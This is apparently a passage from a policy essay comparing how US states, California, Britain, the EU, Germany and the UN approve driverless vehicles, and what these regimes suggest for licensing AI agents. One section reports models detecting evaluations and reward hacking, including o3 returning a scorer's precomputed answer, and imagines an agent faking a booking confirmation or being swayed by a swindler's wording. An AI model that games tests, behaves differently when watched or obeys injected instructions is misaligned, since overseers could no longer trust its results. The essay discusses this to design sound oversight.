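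Another bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, has more support. It would create federal rules for driverless lorries and other large commercial vehicles, and Peters and colleagues report that the House transport committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May. It too relies on a safety case that the maker certifies itself. But Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that the bill would barely extend the federal government's existing power to override state rules on commercial vehicles, and would not cover most robotaxis. House leaders hoped to attach the SELF DRIVE Act to the same package. Wilson's *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* (2026) explains that Congress instead extended the current transport law until 11 December 2026, so the states keep their powers for now.

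### From registration to authorisation

States have used those powers very differently. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*, by Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues at North Carolina State University (2026), compares nine states and the District of Columbia as of January 2026. It sorts most of them into three models: baseline compliance with existing law, self-certification to a state agency, and a permit before operation. Each model generally includes the requirements of the one before it.

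Georgia follows the baseline model. The maker certifies that its vehicle meets federal standards and state law, can reach a minimal risk condition, and will do what the law requires after a crash. The company registers the vehicle as fully autonomous and insures it. No agency reviews the operational design domain or issues a permit, and Georgia requires no special reports afterwards. Vehicles lawfully registered as autonomous in another state may also operate in Georgia. The state's transport department will look at a company's plans on request, but state law prohibits new rules that would further restrict fully autonomous vehicles.

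Arizona also issues no permit, but before a company starts, it must give the transport department a written statement that its vehicles comply with federal standards and traffic law, can reach a minimal risk condition, and have the necessary registration and insurance. It must also send the transport department and the Department of Public Safety a plan for how police and other emergency services should deal with a vehicle that has no driver. If it fails to submit this plan, the state can order it to stop. Waymo and the driverless lorry company Aurora have operated under these rules.

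Texas has become less permissive. Ahsan and colleagues write that it adopted a formal permit requirement from 1 September 2025, as more driverless vehicles arrived and safety concerns grew. The statute took effect on that date but left the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to write the detailed rules, and companies did not need the authorisation until 2026. The requirement covers Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles that run without a driver. An applicant must supply safety documents, proof of insurance and information for emergency services, and confirm that the vehicle meets federal standards and carries a recording device. The authorisation does not need periodic renewal, but the company must report material changes within 30 days. Texas sets no operational design domain, and cities may not add their own rules.

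Ahsan and colleagues group Texas with California because both require authorisation in advance. They acknowledge that the group varies greatly. It also includes Pennsylvania, whose model their detailed comparison describes as "self-certification with elaborate guidelines". The classification is based on whether a state issues a document before operation begins, which matters legally to companies but is less informative about whether anyone at the state agency has assessed the vehicle. In that respect Texas seems closer to Arizona, since an official's review in either state can consist mostly of checking that the company has submitted the right documents.

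The two states do differ in what happens if a company submits nothing. A Texas official can treat an unauthorised driverless car as illegal without showing that it is dangerous. This helps with enforcement even if the authorisation is weak evidence of safety.

### California's two agencies

In California, approval depends on officials' judgment. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants permission in stages, as described in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A manufacturer first needs a permit to test with a safety driver, then a permit for driverless testing, and only then can it apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. For ordinary cars, it must drive 50,000 test miles at each stage, and it must prepare a safety case.

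Because testing happens in stages, the DMV does not have to predict from documents alone how a vehicle will behave without a driver. A safety driver guards against mistakes while the manufacturer collects its first evidence. Driverless testing then shows how the vehicle behaves when no one is there to correct it, which a company cannot test under the German testing permit. However, the manufacturer runs the tests and reports the results itself.

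The DMV's rules on the last stage, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, rely heavily on the manufacturer's own assurances. The company must certify that its driving system is designed to obey traffic law, that the vehicles meet current industry standards for cybersecurity, and that it has tested them and is satisfied that they are safe for public roads. Someone must sign each plan or report under penalty of perjury. The DMV must then approve the application if the papers are complete and the manufacturer's testing satisfies the DMV that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury.

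That second condition is the most important difference between California and Texas. A complete application is not enough if the evidence does not convince the DMV, which may ask for more information and consult outside experts about the safety case. Unlike Germany's KBA, though, the DMV does not have to run its own tests of the vehicle under these rules, so it judges evidence that others have produced.

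Procedure also limits the DMV's discretion. The department must tell the manufacturer within 30 business days whether its application is complete, and has another 30 to point out deficiencies in the content. Before approving a vehicle that needs no driver, it must give public notice and wait 30 days. If it refuses an application, the manufacturer may demand a hearing. Unlike Japan, California does not require a service to benefit local residents, and its cities cannot refuse robotaxis. The manufacturer sends local authorities written notice of the roads, hours and starting date, which lets them plan for the vehicles, and sends the DMV a copy.

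The DMV's permit does not by itself let a company carry paying passengers. For that, the company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates commercial passenger services. The Commission has its own progression from pilot service to deployment, with separate permits for vehicles with and without a safety driver. Ahsan and colleagues list what an applicant for deployment must provide:

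- the relevant permit from the DMV
- authority to operate as a charter-party carrier, the category that covers hired cars with drivers, which it must renew every three years
- evidence of at least 30 days of road testing in California
- its operational design domain, a plan for dealing with the police and collisions, and a passenger safety plan

The passenger safety plan is the part that most clearly belongs to this agency. Even when a car drives flawlessly, a passenger may fall ill or a stranger may try to get in at a red light. A human taxi driver would deal with both problems, but the DMV's review of the driving system does not establish whether the company could. Germany has a similar division, applying passenger transport law in addition to the rules for the vehicle. In California, however, one state agency relies on a permit issued by another, and the city is only notified.

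Zoox needed both federal and state permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. The federal exemption of July 2026 allowed it to commercially deploy a vehicle without a steering wheel or mirrors. Quartz reported that the company was then preparing to charge for rides in Las Vegas, but still needed driverless deployment permits from both Californian agencies.

In April 2026 California opened the same staged permits to heavy lorries, which it had previously excluded. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, reports public wariness and litigation as driverless lorries move from testing into use. These lorries travel long distances between states, so their operators have the strongest reason to want the same rules in every state.

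### Great Britain's scheme, and the part that has started

Unlike the United States, Great Britain has a law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, that requires a national authority to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself. The British government does not plan to start the main scheme until the second half of 2027, but the Act's permits for passenger services have been available since May 2026.

Under the full scheme, a vehicle will first need type approval of its construction. The transport secretary will then decide whether to authorise it as self-driving. To pass the statutory self-driving test, a vehicle must be designed to travel autonomously using some feature, and be capable of doing so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that steers itself but needs its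 owner to keep watching the road therefore fails the test.

The test applies to the places and conditions in which the feature is meant to work, such as a motorway in dry weather. How safe the feature must be will depend on a statement of safety principles that the government has to publish. The authorisation will also specify whether each feature needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who can take over when asked, or can complete a journey without one, as a robotaxi must.

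British law also requires every authorised vehicle to have an authorised self-driving entity, the company answerable for how it drives. This may be the carmaker or the software developer. It must be of good repute and sound financial standing, and able to meet its obligations, which include making sure that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. If a journey has no user-in-charge, a licensed no-user-in-charge operator must oversee it and respond to problems, such as a breakdown or a blocked road. One company can fill both roles, as Waymo might in London. A carmaker that sells vehicles to many taxi firms would probably leave the operator's role to them.

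The separation is useful because the two roles require different skills. A company could write excellent driving software but be bad at answering calls from stranded passengers. Germany similarly distinguishes between manufacturer and keeper, but Britain will license the operator as a business, whereas a German state authority approves a keeper's proposed service in a particular area.

None of this yet applies to a company that wants to start carrying passengers, which can instead seek a permit for an automated passenger service. In England, the transport secretary grants these permits. A permit specifies where the service may run and in which vehicles, and exempts the company from taxi, private hire and bus laws, which were written for vehicles with drivers. If the service resembles a taxi, the local licensing authority must consent. In London this is Transport for London, so the city has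 a veto that San Francisco lacks. The government must also consult the emergency services and road authorities likely to be substantially affected, and consider what would be learned from the service about the needs of older and disabled passengers.

The permit can cover a vehicle that is still on trial and has never passed the self-driving test. Britain has therefore begun with passenger service, which comes last in Germany and California. This lets it gain experience before the main scheme starts, and officials can keep the first services small by limiting the area and the vehicles. But for now they must decide how much risk to accept without the test that Parliament designed for that purpose. In 2026, a permit allows a robotaxi to carry passengers but is not an official finding that it can drive itself safely and legally.

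### What would an authority have to judge about an agent?

All of these regimes allow an authority to approve driverless vehicles. The most useful way to compare them as models for AI agents is by what the authority must be able to judge for itself before it approves a vehicle. An authority that cannot make the judgment the law requires will tend to approve any application with enough paperwork, or refuse them all. A careless approval can be worse than none, because the public will assume that someone has checked.

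Georgia demands the least of its officials. They must establish who owns the vehicle and whether it is insured. An authority could do the same for an AI agent without technical knowledge, and registration would give agents the equivalent of a number plate, which they now lack. But registration alone would leave control of an agent's behaviour entirely to its developer and deployer.

Arizona's approach looks attractive because its police review a plan for how they will deal with the vehicle, which is something they understand. For an agent, the equivalent might be a plan that tells hotels, banks and websites how to reach a responsible person and have the agent stopped. A bank is well placed to judge whether such a plan would work. The company's general declaration is less suited to agents. A declaration that a car will obey traffic law covers a limited set of rules for one activity. A developer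 could hardly know whether a general-purpose agent would obey all the law relevant to any task in any country, and the official who filed the developer's declaration would know even less.

California's DMV has to be satisfied that a driverless car poses no unreasonable risk. It can try to judge this because people know roughly what a car may do wrong, and because the manufacturer has already driven the car where it will operate. An agent that only books hotels could go through similar stages. It might first draft messages and payments for an employee to approve, then act alone within a small budget, and then go into general use. An authority could check how often it paid the wrong amount or cancelled the wrong booking. As with separate deployment approvals, this method fails once the agent's tasks are open-ended, because good results in booking hotels are little evidence of how it will perform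 other tasks.

The British self-driving test has the same limitation, since it assesses whether a vehicle can perform one activity in stated circumstances. The requirements for the companies are more promising. Officials can examine a company's record, finances and staff without understanding its software, and British regulators have long done this for firms that run lorries and buses. An authority applying these requirements to the Manchester firm could already judge whether the firm knows which agents it is running, can stop them promptly, and could pay for the damage if one of them emptied a hotel's booking system.

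Licensing the company does not replace examining the agent where that is possible, because a reputable company can still deploy a bad agent in good faith. Far more firms could use agents than could run robotaxis, and it would be absurd to license every office that subscribes to an agent. But for general-purpose agents whose failures could do serious harm, licensing the company is more honest, because the authority would vouch only for something it had been able to check. California's staged approval suits agents with a settled job, for which an official can specify in advance what would count as a mistake.

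## What must an applicant prove about safety, and could an agent's developer prove it?

An authority that approves driverless cars needs a safety standard and a way to tell whether a car meets it. Britain, the European Union and the United Nations all compare the car with human driving, but they differ on which human driver to use and whether to quantify the comparison.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

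Britain's transport secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles when deciding whether a vehicle passes the self-driving test. The UK Government published a draft in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026), and the law firm CMS (2026) gives 9 September as the closing date for comments.

Under the Automated Vehicles Act, the principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The draft requires only equal safety. This is still a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Law Commissions had consulted on two alternatives: that a vehicle be as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or that it be safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer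 than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else.

Some people wanted a higher standard than careful and competent driving, since a machine does not get tired. The government declined, partly because a stricter standard would go beyond the UN's rules and could delay vehicles that might save lives. Its better reason was that nobody had defined such a standard. When it asked what a driver who met the higher standard would do, many of the answers just described careful and competent driving.

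The draft has ten principles, most of which describe behaviour. A vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and the weather, and behave predictably. It should take particular care around vulnerable people, respond to the emergency services and stay within the limits of its design. It should also improve safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group, such as cyclists. The last principle requires designers to take account of the territory. Any comparison with human drivers has to use similar places and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so a good record on the wide streets of Las Vegas would be weak evidence of safety in London.

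Judging behaviour is attractive partly because driving examiners already do it. The agency that runs British driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval authority to adapt the examiners' framework to automated vehicles, at first for pilot services. The Dutch authority is considering a similar benchmark for lane-keeping systems, based on a driver good enough to enter training as an examiner. Using examiners' judgement partly answers London and Danks, who doubted that anyone could write a standard for recognising a situation. An examiner can judge a car's speed in fog without a written rule for every fog, but she can judge only the situations that arise while she is watching.

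Some people suggested a numerical target instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The UK Government rejected this for several reasons. British trials will be too small for some years to show whether a vehicle meets such a target. A fair benchmark is hard to find, because safety varies between types of road and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. Collisions can also be counted only after they happen, whereas the transport secretary has to decide beforehand.

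These are good reasons not to make approval depend on a number, but they do not establish that well-behaved cars have few collisions. The government expects this to be true, and for common kinds of accident it probably is. However, an examiner might never see a rare software fault, so Britain will depend on the yearly review of the fleet's performance, which the Act also requires, to find such faults.

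### Figures and set tests in the European Union and Germany

A footnote in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggests an indicative target of at most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. A maker may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The Regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations.

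The Regulation also sets precise tests. At speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, the car must not hit a pedestrian who walks out in plain view at up to 5 kilometres an hour. If something hides the pedestrian, the car need only reduce the speed of the impact by at least 20 kilometres an hour. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact exceeds

T = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

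where v is the speed at which the gap is closing, β is the car's braking (normally 6 metres per second squared), ρ is the 0.1 seconds it takes to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds it takes to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres an hour, or 16.7 metres per second, T comes to 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. With less time than that, the law accepts that a crash may happen. Engineers can agree on whether a car has passed such a test, which is a great merit, but somebody has to have thought of the situation first.

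Germany's Road Traffic Act lists the abilities a vehicle must have but sets no numerical thresholds for them. The vehicle must be able to obey traffic rules by itself, avoid accidents, put human life above property, make no distinction between people based on personal characteristics, and reach a minimal risk condition when it cannot lawfully continue. The ordinance published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz contains the detailed technical requirements. Under it, the KBA also examines the manufacturer's plan for functional safety, meaning what the vehicle does when a component fails.

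Examiners use some judgment in turning such lists into tests. Katrin Leicht, an approval engineer interviewed in TÜV NORD's *Are things finally on the move?* (2026), describes the work for an EU type approval. The maker first has to show on paper that its development process and safety concept are adequate. Only then can her team work out pass criteria that suit the system. They test emergency braking on a closed track and observe how the vehicle handles signs, people and four-lane junctions in traffic. They can simulate rain and snow once the maker has proved that the simulation's results are reliable. They also check what the vehicle does after a fault, because stopping on tram tracks, for example, is unsafe. For the German area approval, Leicht says, the law does not specify in detail which tests would show that a vehicle can cope with the proposed streets.

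### The UN's rules

The United Nations has gone further in the same direction. Its forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because vehicle law rests on two treaties. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement decides how much of such a text to put into its own law, and must tell the forum why if it cannot do so.

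The UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives governments six months to object, and the Regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

The draft's general standard is almost the same as Britain's: the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Japan's representative said, in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the rules rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The maker must show that its test environments, including simulations, are credible. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the "center of gravity"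 of the draft and adds that an authority may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

The authority may also have to consider what the standard means. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), under which the applicant would explain how it determines and applies the idea of a competent and careful driver. It could use a set of behaviours or a reference driver, which is a model of how an attentive person would react. This flexibility suits a technology that is still changing, but it would let the applicant help to choose the test for its own car. Two companies could therefore meet the same wording with different levels of safety.

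### What California's test miles prove

California's DMV requires both test miles and an argument that the vehicle is safe before it can be deployed. An ordinary car must cover 50,000 miles at each testing stage, and those miles must extend throughout the operational design domain in which it will work. A low-speed vehicle needs 10,000. A heavy lorry needs 500,000 with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one, though its maker may drive many of these miles in other states if it reports on them fully.

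The safety case has to cover functional safety, the safety of the intended function, the safety of the artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and day-to-day operation. The safety of the intended function concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken, as when a camera mistakes a shadow for a person. The maker also submits the past year's collision reports, a record of braking events and, for Level 4 cars, a record of the times they became immobilised. The rules on applications set no maximum number of collisions, so the DMV has to judge whether the record is good enough.

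Suppose a car has driven n miles without a failure. If it fails with probability p in any given mile, independently of every other mile, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would give the observed result less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn ≈ 2.996, so with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about 3/n per mile. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it to bound the rate of side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered.

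For 50,000 crash-free miles, the upper bound on the failure rate, 3/n, is about one failure in 17,000 miles, which is weak evidence of safety. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, used a rate for American drivers of about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one in roughly 526,000 miles. A car that crashed thirty times as often would still have about a 6% chance of completing California's 50,000 miles without a crash. Half a million crash-free miles would lower the bound to one failure in about 167,000 miles, still about three times the human rate.

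Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so demonstrating a low death rate takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Demonstrating the EU's indicative figure would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles an hour.

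When Kalra and Paddock wrote, no company had driven close to these distances. TÜV NORD reported in March 2026 that Waymo's cars had covered hundreds of millions of driverless kilometres in the United States (275 million miles is about 440 million kilometres). So a company can gather this kind of evidence, but only by running a large service for years, which it needs permission to do. An authority that required statistical proof about deaths before granting the first permit would never grant one. This is the best argument for Britain's decision to assess how vehicles behave at the start and wait until later to count casualties.

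Test miles have other uses. Fifty thousand of them will probably expose a fault that occurs once every thousand miles, such as stopping at roadworks. They also reveal situations the engineers had not imagined, provide a check on the simulations, and give some evidence of whether the company can keep a fleet running and report problems honestly. This does not prove that the car is as safe as a human driver, and officials should not tell the public that it does.

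### Approval on the model of drug trials

London and Danks also objected that raw mileage does not show where a vehicle drove or what it encountered. For that reason, they considered a claim of two million miles without an accident "relatively uninformative". Two million miles on an empty desert road would be little evidence that the vehicle could handle a school run safely.

They proposed that authorities approve driverless vehicles much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. In both cases, they argued, the product acts in a complicated and changing environment, and nobody knows every factor that makes it work or fail. Testing would begin in simulation and on closed sites, where engineers can vary the conditions until the system fails. It would then move to closely monitored trials on real roads, starting in easy conditions and adding difficulties by design. A confirmatory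 stage would then measure reliability in ordinary traffic, at first with trained engineers supervising. The regulator would approve the vehicle only for the contexts in which it had met a benchmark, and would keep monitoring it afterwards, as drug regulators watch for side effects.

In this scheme, the regulator approves what London and Danks call an "ensemble", which consists of the hardware, the software and the developers' assumptions about where the system will work. Their example is a delivery truck that runs between a freight terminal and a few depots. If its owner sends the same truck to any address in the city, the truck becomes part of a different ensemble, which needs new evidence.

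California's sequence of permits broadly resembles this plan because it removes the safety driver in stages and limits approval to an operational design domain. Its tests are less similar. A drug company agrees in advance what its trial will measure and usually compares the drug with another treatment or a placebo. California's deployment rules set a test distance and require the maker to cover its whole domain, but they do not prescribe a series of increasingly difficult situations or a pass mark for each. The safety case may fill this gap if the maker has planned its tests well. The DMV can ask about those tests, but the usefulness of its questions depends on which staff ask them.

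Unlike patients in a drug trial, a cyclist beside a test vehicle has not consented to the risk, and neither have bystanders affected by the trial of an AI agent. London and Danks accept this ethical objection but reply that some learning on public roads is unavoidable, so it is better to have a regulator with the power to stop the experiment. That seems right, though this power protects people less if the regulator is slow to learn that something has gone wrong.

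### Would 3,000 clean tasks prove that an agent is safe?

The rule of three applies to tasks as well as miles. If the developer of the Manchester booking agent runs it on 3,000 test bookings and none causes harm, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful bookings is below one in 1,000. If customers then make a million bookings a year through the agent, nearly a thousand could still be harmful at a rate within that limit.

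An agent's developer can test much faster than a carmaker. It can run thousands of copies at once against simulated hotels and collect three million test bookings at modest cost, whereas a hundred cars would need years to drive the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. If the amount of testing were the only problem, agents would be easier to license than cars.

But the formula assumes the tasks are independent. A tester might produce 3,000 bookings by changing the names and dates in thirty basic situations. If the agent treats every version of a situation alike, the tester has made only thirty observations, and the bound is 3/30, or one harmful booking in ten. Driving fifty thousand miles around the same few streets would have the same defect. Copies of an agent share one model, so if one copy makes a mistake in a given situation, the others are likely to make it too.

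The test tasks must also be representative of the agent's future work, but nobody can draw a representative sample of everything that customers will ask a general-purpose agent to do next year. Some people will also try to make the agent fail, whereas few people in traffic study a car's weaknesses in order to steal from it. A swindler who finds wording that persuades the agent to pay a false invoice can send it to every firm that uses the agent, and the failure rate in honest bookings does not show how often this would work.

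A harmful booking is also harder to recognise than a crash. The family that loses its provisional reservation may never complain to anyone connected with the test. Before the developer can count harmless tasks, it needs a definition of harm that includes people outside the conversation and a way to find out what happened to them.

The most troubling problem is that an agent may behave differently because it recognises a test. In the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, regulators found that diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust for its duration. Engineers had installed that software on purpose, but a language model can learn the signs of a test from its training without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones.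 The best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human comparison group, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Models have improved a great deal since then. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

Such loopholes matter because training rewards a model for scoring well, which it can sometimes do without doing the work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 model was supposed to write fast code, but instead it found the answer that the scoring program had already calculated and returned that. A booking agent with the same tendency might learn to send its examiner a convincing confirmation for a room it had never reserved.

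If an agent can tell when it is under test, 3,000 clean results bound its rate of harm only in situations that it takes for tests. More tests of the same kind would not reduce any difference between its behaviour in those situations and its behaviour elsewhere. The test results alone cannot establish whether the developer's agent behaves better when it detects a test, though many agents may behave the same either way.

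The obvious remedy is to test the agent on real work, which staged permission like California's would allow. While an employee approves the agent's bookings, the tasks are representative and lack the artificial details that reveal a simulation. The agent may still notice that somebody reviews its work, so the developer would have to compare those results with the later stage, in which it acts alone. The drug-trial model is more useful here than a mileage requirement because it provides for deliberate comparison between stages. It also deals sensibly with a change of job. In London and Danks's terms, the hotel-booking agent becomes a different ensemble when the firm gives it the payroll, and its clean booking record does not carry over.

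### A careful and competent agent

The "careful and competent" standard is useful for cars because millions of people drive and there is broad agreement on how to do it well. There is a driving test, a Highway Code and a record of road deaths. Nobody counts how many of every thousand hotel bookings made by human staff are harmful, so an authority would have no human rate to compare with the agent's.

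The "careful" part of the phrase transfers fairly well to agents. Several of Britain's principles need little rewording: obey the law, behave predictably, consider people who are easily harmed, respond to officials and stay within the limits of your design. A careful agent would also check before doing something irreversible, and would not treat an instruction in a stranger's email as one from its employer. An examiner could watch for these habits in almost any office work.

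Competence is specific to a job. A good event organiser would not necessarily make a passable bookkeeper, or a good bookkeeper a passable organiser. An authority could ask experienced organisers to judge an agent's bookings, as the Dutch propose to measure a car against a would-be examiner, but for a general-purpose agent it would need a panel for every trade. It could not infer competence in one trade from competence in another. People who do a difficult job well are usually presumed able to manage an easy one, but that presumption has often failed for language models.

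A general-purpose agent could therefore pass a test of carefulness and still be incompetent at the task a customer gives it. Carefulness would reduce the damage if it included stopping to ask when a task was beyond the agent's ability. This resembles the British principle that a vehicle should recognise its limits. That is difficult even for a car, whose limits include rain and darkness, and harder for a language model, whose limits are not tied to conditions that can be forecast.

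### Do safety cases work better?

A safety case can be adapted from cars to agents more easily than a distance requirement can, because it does not prescribe one kind of evidence. The developer must also state the assumptions behind it, including that the tests resemble real use, so a sceptical reader can challenge them.

For the Manchester agent, the main claim might be that it will not cause serious financial loss while booking hotels. The developer could support this with the test bookings, but a limit on the payment card would be a better starting point. If the bank refuses any payment above £5,000, the agent cannot make a £50,000 payment, even if it is confused or behaves differently when tested. Checking the bank's limit takes far fewer tests, and the results do not depend on the agent's honesty. Other claims might be that the agent can send messages only from one mailbox, and that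 an employee must approve every cancellation. Claims like these make the case stronger because they rely less on predicting what the model will do.

Each restriction that makes the safety argument easier also makes the agent less useful, but a safety claim about an agent that may do any office work would need a complete list of hazards, which nobody could write. Ullrich and colleagues do not expect formal proofs of safety for complex AI systems at this stage, even in driving, because the systems' behaviour depends on the data they receive as well as on their design. They recommend that developers monitor whether real inputs still resemble the data used in development, and narrow the system's scope or change its design if they do not. A safety case for an agent would need to include evidence from such monitoring, because the description of the agent's work can become false even if the software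 has not changed.

The value of a safety case also depends on how well the official can assess it, because the applicant writes it, knows far more than the official and has every reason to present the evidence favourably. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026), a paper on automated driving, proposes building confidence in the whole case from the bottom up, by judging how well the evidence supports each claim. This is slow, but it is better than trusting a case because its diagram looks convincing. California lets its officials consult outside experts, and an authority for agents would need to do so even more often, because it would have no tradition of driving examiners to draw on.

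The UN's requirement that test environments be credible may be the most useful part of these regimes for agents. A carmaker has to show that simulated rain affects its sensors as real rain does. The developer of an agent that books hotels could be required to show that its simulated hotels are hard to tell from real ones, that the agent behaves the same when it believes nobody is checking, and that someone verified the results instead of relying on the agent's own scoring program. With this evidence and firm limits imposed from outside the agent, the developer could make a convincing safety case. For an agent allowed to do anything an office worker does, a developer could prove that particular harms are impossible, such as spending above the card's limit, but not that the agent is careful and competent in general.

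## How are vehicles confined to approved conditions, and can a general-purpose agent be confined?

A bank's limit on a payment card caps what a booking agent can spend with it, whatever the agent tries to do. Driverless vehicles have comparable limits on streets, speed and weather. The maker declares some of these limits in the operational design domain, and an authority sets others when it approves the operating area.

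### Where each regime draws the line

Germany's 2021 Act includes the operating area in its definition of a driverless vehicle, which "can perform the driving task independently within a defined operating area" (translation by the Library of Congress, 2021). The law firm Ashurst's *In pole position* notes that the rules set no maximum size for this area and that one vehicle may have several.

An approved area can become unusable. Under the ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, the authority can suspend approval if roadworks remove lane markings that the vehicle needs, unless the keeper shows that the vehicle can still operate safely. The authority must revoke the approval if it learns that the vehicle has driven itself outside its area. The ordinance makes no exception for short or harmless excursions, so a prudent keeper would keep the vehicle some distance inside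 the boundary.

In Japan, the transport ministry's conditions of use and the operator's plan limit how a driverless vehicle may operate. According to a 2022 description of the draft rules by the law firm Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu, "specified automated operation" also requires a system that can stop the vehicle safely when its conditions no longer hold. A vehicle that could only sound an alarm would not qualify.

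In California, a maker declares its vehicles' operational design domain in its application to the DMV, and the permit then limits the vehicles to that domain. The maker must also list the conditions its vehicles cannot handle reliably, such as certain weather or types of road. Under the California DMV rules, it needs new approval to enter a new area, use a new type of road, change its hours, remove a listed restriction or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. Each application for such a change must include an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, at least 25,000 more test miles.

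Heavy lorries face tighter limits. They may drive themselves only on specified routes. They may use local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less only on a direct route between depots and similar places. A lorry may take another route if safety requires it to keep moving, but not to save time.

When Britain's main scheme starts, each authorisation will specify the locations and circumstances in which a feature may drive the vehicle. These could be as broad as motorways in dry weather, which would resemble an operational design domain more than a German operating area. A broad description suits privately owned cars, since nobody can list every road their owners will use. The passenger-service permits that companies can already obtain, however, specify a geographic area.

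### What keeps a car inside

California requires the maker to certify that the vehicle is designed to be incapable of driving itself outside its domain. Makers can realistically meet this requirement where the limit is geographical, because the car works out its position from satellites and from what its sensors recognise, compares it with a stored map, and plans routes only along approved streets. The maker must also certify that it has a process for keeping its maps up to date.

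Weather limits are harder to keep to, because a storm can reach a car that was inside its domain when it set off. The maker therefore has to explain how the system recognises weather that requires it to stop, and what it does once outside its domain. A driver or remote driver might take over, or the system might pull clear of the traffic lanes or continue until it finds a safe place.

Since July 2026, makers have also had to certify that they can respond to emergency geofences, temporary boundaries set by the emergency services. A fire officer at a burning building, for example, can send an official message marking out the surrounding streets. Within two minutes, the maker must direct its fleet to leave or avoid them for as long as the officer specifies. The deadline covers only the instruction, so a robotaxi stuck in traffic may take longer to leave. The officer can therefore shrink the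 permitted area without first persuading the DMV or the company that the original permit was wrong.

### Stopping, and what comes after

A car that cannot continue within its limits must reach a minimal risk condition. In the Bundestag's 2021 wording, either the vehicle or its technical supervisor can initiate this. A German vehicle must monitor its own equipment and enter this condition if a fault affects anything it needs to drive safely. After a defect, it may travel to its stopping place only at walking pace with its hazard lights on.

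The technical supervisor must then find out why the vehicle stopped and whether it needed to, and record the result, before letting it continue. If a defect caused the stop, a person must drive the vehicle until it is repaired. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, it must leave the road immediately, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored data.

Bitkom wants authorities to interpret this duty of immediate removal practicably and in line with the rules for conventional vehicles. That seems fair for a single breakdown, since an ordinary car may wait for a tow truck. But driverless cars can also stop together, as about twenty Cruise vehicles did when they lost their connection, and an operator with one tow truck could not then clear the street. California asks the maker to describe in advance how it will deal with stopped vehicles and which staff will do what, including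 after a network failure.

### A domain for a purchasing agent

The conditions for an agent have to describe what it can reach and what it can commit its deployer to. Suppose the Manchester firm wants an agent to buy its office supplies. The developer might declare an operational design domain that includes orders of up to £2,000 from online catalogues in English, on which it has tested the agent. The firm could then seek permission for the following smaller domain, in which something other than the agent enforces each limit.

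| Dimension | What the agent may do | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Search supplier catalogues, place orders and read delivery notices. No open web browser and no running of code. | The software that passes on the agent's requests |
| Accounts | Use one buyer's account at each supplier and one mailbox. No administrator rights. | The suppliers' and the firm's login systems |
| Spending | £500 an order and £3,000 a month. No credit or subscriptions. | The card issuer and the suppliers' account settings |
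| Data | Read stock levels, past orders and the office address. No staff or customer records. | The firm's database permissions |
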